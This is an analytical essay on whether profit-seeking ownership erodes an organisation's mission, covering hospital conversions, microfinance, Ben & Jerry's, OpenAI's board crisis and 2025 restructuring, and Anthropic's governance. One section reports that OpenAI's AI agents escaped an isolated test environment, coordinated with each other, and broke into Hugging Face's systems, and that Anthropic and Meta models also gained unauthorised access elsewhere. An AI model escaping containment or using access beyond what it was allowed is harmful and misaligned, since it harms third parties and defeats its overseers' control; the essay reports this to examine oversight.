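Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often a change of ownership damages a mission, because changes that go well attract little attention. Hospitals offer better evidence, since many American nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit and researchers can measure what happened to their patients.

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, compared changes at 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with changes over the same period at 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, did not worsen relative to the comparison group. The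 converted hospitals also did not treat a smaller share of poor, Black or Hispanic patients. The new owners apparently made more money without causing any harm to patients that the study measured.

In *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) had found worse results with older data. Deaths rose in the first one or two years after a hospital became for-profit, while profits rose and staffing fell. The harm shrank after that. They argued that a profit-seeking owner would cut the kinds of quality that patients find hard to observe. Hospitals that went from for-profit to nonprofit or public ownership did not show the same decline in quality.

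The kind of buyer may matter too. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals acquired by private equity firms, which usually aim to resell a company within a few years, with 259 others. Complications that patients picked up in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by about 25 per cent relative to the comparison group. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, possibly because the acquired hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. Many of these hospitals already had for-profit owners, so the study tests the effect of short-term ownership more than the loss of a charitable mission.

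The evidence on microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, is similarly mixed. Many began as charities and later sought commercial funding, and critics expected them to abandon their poorest customers for richer ones who borrow more. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, studied 379 institutions in 74 countries over eleven years. They found that the average loan had not grown across the industry as a whole and that lenders had not shifted towards customers in cities. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007) found signs of drift among 124 institutions, but mainly in lenders to individuals as they grew larger, while lenders to groups stayed closer to the poor.

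Loan size is a crude measure of a mission, however. The Mexican lender Compartamos started as a charity, became a company and sold shares to the public in 2007. It still made small loans to poor women, so it would pass a test based on loan size. But Richard Rosenberg calculated in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007) that borrowers were paying around 100 per cent interest a year, including tax. Development organisations were among the large shareholders that profited from the sale, so having owners with a public purpose did not guarantee low prices.

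A company owned by a foundation usually cannot be bought unless the foundation agrees. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared such companies in Denmark with others and found that the foundation-owned companies changed managers less often, borrowed more cautiously and survived longer. Supporters of this kind of ownership often cite a 60 per cent chance of surviving for forty years, against 10 per cent for other companies. Some of that gap probably exists because founders tend to donate businesses that are already doing well. Survival also does not show that a company kept its promises.

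These studies show that a mission can survive under profit-seeking owners. They give less reason to trust promises that no outsider can monitor. An American hospital has to satisfy licensing authorities and Medicare whoever owns it, which may be one reason quality held up in the largest of these studies. DeepMind's ethics board had no comparable authority behind it.

### Which promises could be enforced

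When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the contract allowed two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together, to sue Unilever if it broke its commitments on matters such as staff benefits, a living wage, keeping the company in Vermont for five years and a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses. This right was narrower than the one a spokesperson described, according to Food Online, which was that two directors could sue Unilever at its expense if it violated the agreement. Unilever had to pay Morgan and Furman's reasonable legal fees, and nobody could amend those clauses without their signatures. They signed when the parties changed the terms of the fund in July 2000.

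Ben & Jerry's itself held the right to enforce the clauses on its social mission, and Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's. The independent directors could, as individuals, enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors, which helps explain why their challenge to the new eligibility rules survived. A seller who wants a promise to last therefore has to give the right to sue to someone the buyer cannot appoint, dismiss or stop funding.

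It also helps if a breach is easy to prove. The claims that survived in full in August 2026 concern money that Unilever allegedly failed to pay under the 2022 settlement, including $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. A judge can check whether a payment arrived much more easily than whether a blocked post about Gaza damaged the "essential integrity" of a brand. An AI laboratory could likewise ask a buyer to guarantee a fixed budget for safety research, or outside testing before each release, rather than make a general promise to act responsibly.

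Even a precise promise that the right people can enforce may fail if the courts are slow. The directors filed their suit in November 2024, and it took the judge 21 months to rule on who could bring it. By then most of them had left the board, and no court had decided whether Unilever had broken its promise about the mission.

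## Why was OpenAI's board unable to remove its chief executive in 2023?

Unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whose owner could outlast them, OpenAI's directors had no owner above them and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking any investor. Altman presented this as a safeguard against reckless development. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. In November the board fired him, and four days later it agreed to take him back. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that the board couldn't fire Altman after all.

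### Why a nonprofit took investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders believed that the most powerful AI systems would be those trained with the most computing power, and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. When it announced a new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, OpenAI (2019) explained that no existing legal form seemed to let it raise that much while keeping the mission first. Investors and employees could hold stakes in this "capped-profit" company, with returns limited to a fixed multiple of the original investment. The nonprofit would receive everything above that.

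The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion before the cap applied, as TechCrunch noted at the time. Later investors negotiated lower caps, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. A cap of 100 times limits investors' returns only if the company is extraordinarily successful, so it hardly weakens their interest in ordinary success. OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with conventional shares in 2025.

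The board of OpenAI's nonprofit ran the subsidiary through a company that the nonprofit wholly owned, according to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024). The directors owed a duty to the nonprofit's charitable purposes and owed none to investors. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

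These rules dealt thoroughly with what investors could demand from the board, but they did not oblige employees to keep working for OpenAI or investors to put in more money.

### What Microsoft supplied and received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. To pay for more computing power, OpenAI planned to license some of its technology rather than build a product, which it said would change its focus (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling the technology. According to Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026), Microsoft received a share of the profits and an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models. It invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and gave OpenAI large discounts on computing.

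Microsoft eventually owned 49 per cent of a company within the OpenAI group but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The charter asked directors to represent humanity, and they would also decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI. A Microsoft director would therefore have helped decide when Microsoft's own rights ended.

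An investor without a board seat can still influence an organisation's work. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) recounts an episode from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had doubts about Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's game-playing systems and robotic hand did not impress him, because he wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger language model to win his approval. After the deal, some members of the team led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had more access to the technology than Altman had told them.

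Witnesses addressed whether OpenAI needed this money in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, an early donor who now runs a competing AI company, had sued in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, testified that the difference capital made to the technology was like the difference between "an ant and a cat". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that commercial products required enormous computing power but said the mission did not necessarily require it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Both may be right, because a nonprofit can study the dangers of AI on donations but probably can't build the most powerful systems that way. OpenAI had chosen to build those systems, and that choice led it to depend on Microsoft.

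Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI as well. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not easily reverse its decision to invest, because it was relying on OpenAI to develop much of its core technology. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

### The five days

In November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever, the technology entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). RTÉ reported that Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying".

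On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. It told Nadella a minute before the news became public, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, which he had chaired, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

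By Saturday Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company for OpenAI's departing staff, according to trial documents reported by California Insider. Murati tried to bring Altman and Brockman back in different roles. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday 20 November, Nadella, who had already offered Altman a job, said publicly that anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI should come to Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati was the first to sign, and the signatories included Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired.

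On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft later gained an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote.

### Who could withhold what

Employees could refuse to work, whatever they had signed about the charter, and outside investors could refuse to buy their shares. Before the crisis, employees were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out of such sales and considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The dismissal therefore threatened to cost many employees a great deal of money within weeks. Aprill and colleagues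 thought the letter would have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from the valuation.

Money was probably not the only motive for signing. Murati later testified that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her signature is therefore poor evidence that she trusted him. She and others who signed may have thought that OpenAI would collapse without him.

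Microsoft could withhold computing power, which Confino called its "bigger trump card", but the reported testimony does not show that it threatened to do so. Cutting off OpenAI would also have hurt Microsoft's own customers, and Nadella said his priority was to keep their services running. Offering the staff jobs was less damaging to Microsoft and probably more effective. The offer meant that some 700 people could move together to a company that already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Otherwise, they would have had to find new employers, and many might have waited to see what the board did next.

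Nadella testified that he had also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The staff evidently had other places to go. If Microsoft had stayed out, OpenAI might still have lost many of them, but more slowly, and the board would have had time to make its case.

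The board could not remove Altman's influence by firing him. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gained so much power inside OpenAI and Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge.

The witnesses disagreed about how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. People Matters reported that McCauley said Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, while Nadella denied demanding it. The jury saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors. Altman testified that he came back at the board's invitation. Musk's lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning, which, according to California Insider, included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

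These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If a partner has offered jobs to an organisation's staff and the board expects nearly all of them to leave, the board may well invite its former chief executive back without the partner demanding anything. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### Did the board defeat itself?

Nadella blamed the board's incompetence. According to The American Bazaar, he said he had first wanted to know whether there had been fraud, a security problem or an ethical violation, and that the board never gave him a clear explanation. In testimony quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, he said the board's phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so closely involved with OpenAI.

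Much of the evidence supports him. Sutskever had been gathering material on Altman for a year, yet the board published only one vague sentence of explanation. The interim chief executive it chose, Mira Murati, wanted Altman back and exchanged text messages with him during the crisis. CBS News reported one exchange in which Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and Murati replied that they were "very bad".

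The directors also failed to use their best witness, Murati. She told the court in 2026 that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If she had told the staff this on the first weekend, some of them might have hesitated to sign.

The directors had a reason to keep the dismissal secret beforehand, because warning Microsoft or the staff would have given Altman time to organise against them. That does not explain why they said so little afterwards. They may have misjudged how people would react because they knew too little about the company they supervised. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley believed OpenAI's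 structure could resist investors, but said it worked only if executives kept the board informed.

A fuller explanation might not have satisfied Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, and it would have done little to reassure investors who thought OpenAI's value depended on Altman. The board's mistakes probably explain why it lost within days and with almost no support. But a board can survive such mistakes if its staff and partners have no better alternative. OpenAI's board was least prepared to persuade its staff and partners, and it had to do so almost at once because they had other options.

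### A dispute about trust

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Toner had said much the same in November 2023, when she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

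Earlier accounts gave safety a larger role. The *New York Times* reported that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion, and that Sutskever feared Altman was releasing products without enough thought for the risks. Toner had also co-written a paper arguing that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews, and the paper appears to have caused a conflict between her and Altman. The sworn testimony fits the review better than it fits these accounts, because the former directors described a pattern of dishonesty and did not identify a dangerous model they were trying to stop.

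Trust and safety are hard to separate in practice, though, because directors who don't work at a laboratory learn about its models' dangers mainly from its executives, and cannot supervise safety if they cannot believe them. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely claims that none was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right. Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and regretted the "misunderstandings". According to The Mendocino Voice, when Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled people, Altman said he disagreed with them.

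### How far this was capture

OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove Altman, but it reversed its decision because it could not run the organisation without people who opposed his removal. This is close to capture, although capture in the strict sense means control by outsiders, and most of the pressure came from OpenAI's own employees. Microsoft and the share buyers made the employees' threat more believable and gave them more reason to make it, but nobody has shown that either could have restored Altman without the staff.

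Strategic compulsion explains much less of the directors' decision to take Altman back. Competition mattered mainly because other AI companies wanted to hire OpenAI's researchers, not because one of those companies was about to overtake OpenAI.

The board's failure to remove Altman damaged safety indirectly. No model that the board considered dangerous was at issue, so the case also does not show investors forcing a board to release one. A board can order more testing or delay a release, but an executive who disagrees has less reason to obey if he knows the directors cannot replace him. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo had the same legal power to dismiss Altman as the old board, but they had seen what happened to the directors who used it. Campbell, who was still working at OpenAI when they took over, testified that the new directors lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had.

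## How much control has OpenAI's nonprofit kept since the 2025 restructuring?

OpenAI's investors had no vote on its board, but they could attach conditions to new funding. In October 2024, eleven months after Altman's return, they invested $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional corporate structure. Press reports at the time said it had two years to do so. The new structure would give investors ordinary shares, uncapped profits and possibly board seats, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*.

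Repaying $6.6 billion was probably a smaller worry for OpenAI than raising its next round. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). It was smaller in 2024, but it already depended on repeated funding rounds, and its investors had now shown what they would expect before funding the next one.

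### The plan to cut the nonprofit loose

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and leaving the nonprofit as a separate charity. The charity would have funded good causes with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security", in the words of Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October in response to news that OpenAI was planning such a change. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charitable assets held in that state.

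OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings's office has an interest in taking the credit, but its account is plausible because nobody else had both a reason to object and the legal standing to hold up the deal. Opponents petitioned against the revised plan, and OpenAI (2025) responded in a May letter to Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. In October both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments.

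SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, still completed a $41 billion investment two months after the settlement, even though OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The investors' condition therefore explains the end of the profit caps much better than it explains the attempt to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's leaders had offered to give up more than investors turned out to need. Investors may have wanted the nonprofit gone and settled for less, or they may have expected it to use its powers so rarely that they didn't mind.

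### Who owns what

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, Microsoft received 27 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation also has rights to further shares. At the end of 2025, its equity was worth about $140.2 billion and those rights were worth another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

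These shares replaced the nonprofit's claim to everything above the investors' profit caps. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps had allowed investors $600 billion in total:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
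| $811 billion | $211 billion | $211 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The restructuring left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI's profits are ordinary, but worse off if AI makes its owners richer than any company has ever been. OpenAI had designed its caps on investors' returns for that second outcome. The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake can also shrink as the company issues new shares to raise money.

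Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has achieved AGI, whichever comes first, Fortune (2025) reported. It is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Because OpenAI can now use other suppliers, Microsoft would find it harder to halt OpenAI's work by switching off its servers. The purchase commitment creates a different kind of dependence, because OpenAI needs steady sales to pay for it.

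### How the Class N stock works

The nonprofit Foundation's control of OpenAI comes from a special class of shares, called Class N common stock, and does not depend on its share of the profits. Ebrahim is therefore mistaken in arguing that the nonprofit in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only a 26 per cent stake. Fortune (2026) made the same inference.

The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs its written approval to:

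- change the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, or amend its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors;
- rewrite its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

An investor with 40 per cent of the ordinary shares therefore could not appoint any directors. But the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

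The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but does not use that word about removing them. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, although the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The Foundation can also give up the stock. It would have to notify Bonta's office at least 21 days before agreeing to any change that removed its sole right to appoint directors, but the decision belongs to its own board. Outsiders would find it very hard to take control from the Foundation without the board's consent, so whether it keeps control depends largely on who sits on that board.

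### The duty to think only of the mission

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) balance the mission against shareholders' returns, but on "safety and security issues" OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

The directors' duty to the mission clearly bars them from voting to release a model early because SoftBank wants a return or a funding round is about to close. But they may still argue that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead and leave humanity worse off, since that argument is about the mission. The duty therefore protects against capture by investors much better than against pressure to keep up with competitors.

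The company must also publish OpenAI's charter, whose stop-and-assist clause commits OpenAI to helping a safety-conscious rival that is about to build AGI. The clause at least partly answers the argument for racing, although it does not apply if the rival seems reckless.

OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security issues". Releasing a model that could help someone break into computer systems surely counts. But spending less on monitoring, or building a data centre before the security team is ready, might look like an ordinary business decision. Whoever classifies a decision also determines whether directors may consider money when making it.

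### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract.

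Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates, rather than the committee, normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in, but only if it knows that something is wrong.

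When OpenAI announced the settlement, the critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and had at other times caused delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

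This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives put in front of it. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee already had its powers in September 2024, so one or both requests may date from before the restructuring. The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that mattered little to them. A request for a delay of several months during a funding round would be a much harder test of the committee's power.

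### What the Hugging Face incident tested

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was the first serious public test of the committee's oversight.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In May a team noticed that agents meant to work separately were messaging one another, but did not understand the significance. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After an internal server crashed in early July, the company fixed it and resumed testing within days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

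Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about these signs. If nobody did, its right to halt a release was useless. Kolter's right to information may not have helped much either, because he is entitled to what the company's directors receive, and executives may tell them nothing. The directors who dismissed Altman had much the same problem getting information from executives.

If the committee did know, it had to decide whether to intervene when there was not yet a release to stop. Its oversight covers development as well as deployment, and the approval right may cover internal testing, but the memorandum describes the committee's power most precisely for releases. Some of the worst accidents could happen before release, while a company is training or testing a model.

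The incident does not show that OpenAI's directors put profit first, because poor monitoring and a series of bad judgements could also have caused it. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which have quite different structures, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three and classifies OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only duty as "potentially noncompliant". That seems to justify an investigation, but not yet a finding of noncompliance.

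OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August, the company announced new safeguards and slowed some of its training. California's attorney general opened his own investigation, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. It would be useful to know what the committee knew in June, when stopping the evaluation could still have prevented the attack.

### Who does the committee's work?

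A few part-time directors cannot read test logs, interview engineers and check an executive's account of an incident by themselves, so they need staff who answer to them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation still had no chief executive.

Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The directors could therefore insist on the staff the Foundation needs, so a shortage would be hard to blame on investors or the company's executives.

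The directors may not see oversight as the Foundation's job. When Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation could supervise a research laboratory without having its own, but it is odd for the chair of the body responsible for supervision to describe it mainly as a source of grants.

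### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Replacing the company's leadership for neglecting safety would take the votes of six directors, and at least four of them would be judging a board they sit on.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed to both boards two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists personal investments by directors and executives. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Several of the people responsible for resisting commercial pressure therefore have money or business relationships at stake beyond OpenAI itself, though this does not prove that anyone acted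 improperly.

Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board judges whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Directors who serve on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

One argument for sharing directors is that it keeps the nonprofit informed. The old board knew too little to supervise Altman, and people who sit on the company's board should at least hear about a major product before the public does. But the two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board can observe the company's meetings, so they can get information without taking on a duty to shareholders.

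The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint the second of them. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline and after the Hugging Face incident. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum. OpenAI did appoint only as many as the memorandum required, but a director who understands how models fail could matter more than a third or fourth generalist. Christiano can ask Kolter's committee questions that executives would struggle to deflect. But he and Kolter have only two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

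Ellen Aprill, who had worked on OpenAI's nonprofit control before the restructuring, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than the plan that would have left the nonprofit handing out grants. But she worried about directors who sit on both boards, because "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### A very rich charity

OpenAI's supporters can point to how much wealthier the nonprofit has become. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $167 billion in assets, more than any other American charity. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, as part of a plan that includes $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more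 resilient to AI. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reported that by December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

Taylor argues that the structure makes commercial success serve the mission, because the Foundation has more to give away as OpenAI becomes more valuable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports both this argument and complaints that the Foundation gives too little. A private foundation normally has to pay out 5 per cent of its assets a year, which on $167 billion would be over $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule does not apply to it. But most of its wealth is in shares of a private company, which it can't easily turn into grants.

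The source of the Foundation's grant money matters more for control of the technology than the size of the grants, because the money comes from its equity in OpenAI. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on the equity it held at the end of 2025. Its directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests in a safety decision, but the Foundation is now one of the largest shareholders, and they could sincerely tell themselves that the lost money would have cured diseases.

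Earlier conversions in California kept the charity and the business further apart. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a separate foundation. Critics also point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a group of pharmaceutical companies but has an independent board. This suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit could have kept control without having nearly the same people on both boards.

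### The missing word "safely"

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI shortened this to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026) compared the filings in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that OpenAI had deleted almost all of the earlier text.

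Ebrahim sees the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, and he thinks it will make the boards harder to hold to account. The timing looks bad, but the legal effect is probably small because the memorandum preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not as summarised on its tax form. The memorandum also contains a safety duty that is more specific than the word "safely". Jennings's office still describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

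Fortune counted six changes to the mission statement in nine filings, so OpenAI had never treated the wording on the form as fixed. The other deletion may be more revealing, because OpenAI had just promised its investors uncapped returns and could hardly still claim to be "unconstrained" by the need to make money.

### The first annual report and the stock market

The memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when the Not For Private Gain coalition checked in September, and there was no clear sign of it in news coverage by early December. The coalition had asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and what executives told it before the Hugging Face attack.

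Until OpenAI publishes those details, much of the public scrutiny comes from campaigners. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, seeking their internal communications and any links to Musk. The attorneys general can see more, because the memorandum entitles California to regular meetings with the Foundation and the company, but those meetings are private.

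A stock market listing would bring more disclosure. OpenAI had filed initial paperwork by July 2026, but in November it was aiming to list in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It was also completing a private funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI is losing nearly $11 billion a quarter and can't put off raising money for long, so investors can still put pressure on it by withholding the next payment, even though they cannot appoint a director.

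Not For Private Gain want OpenAI to confirm that the Class N stock and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force if the company goes public. Nothing in the memorandum ends them at that point, but new investors may press the Foundation to accept weaker terms, and the Foundation has the power to agree.

A stock market listing could also make the Foundation more independent. Campaigners already want it to spread its investments in case the AI boom ends. Once OpenAI is listed, the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares on the open market and keep its Class N stock. It would still appoint every director, and it would have much less money at stake when its safety committee stopped a release.

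## Can a trust and founder shares protect Anthropic's mission from its investors?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business. Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides the power to appoint directors between seven of its founders and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Outside investors cannot outvote either group. But Anthropic still has to pay for its computers, and the companies that supply them also own a large part of it.

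### What Anthropic needs from outsiders

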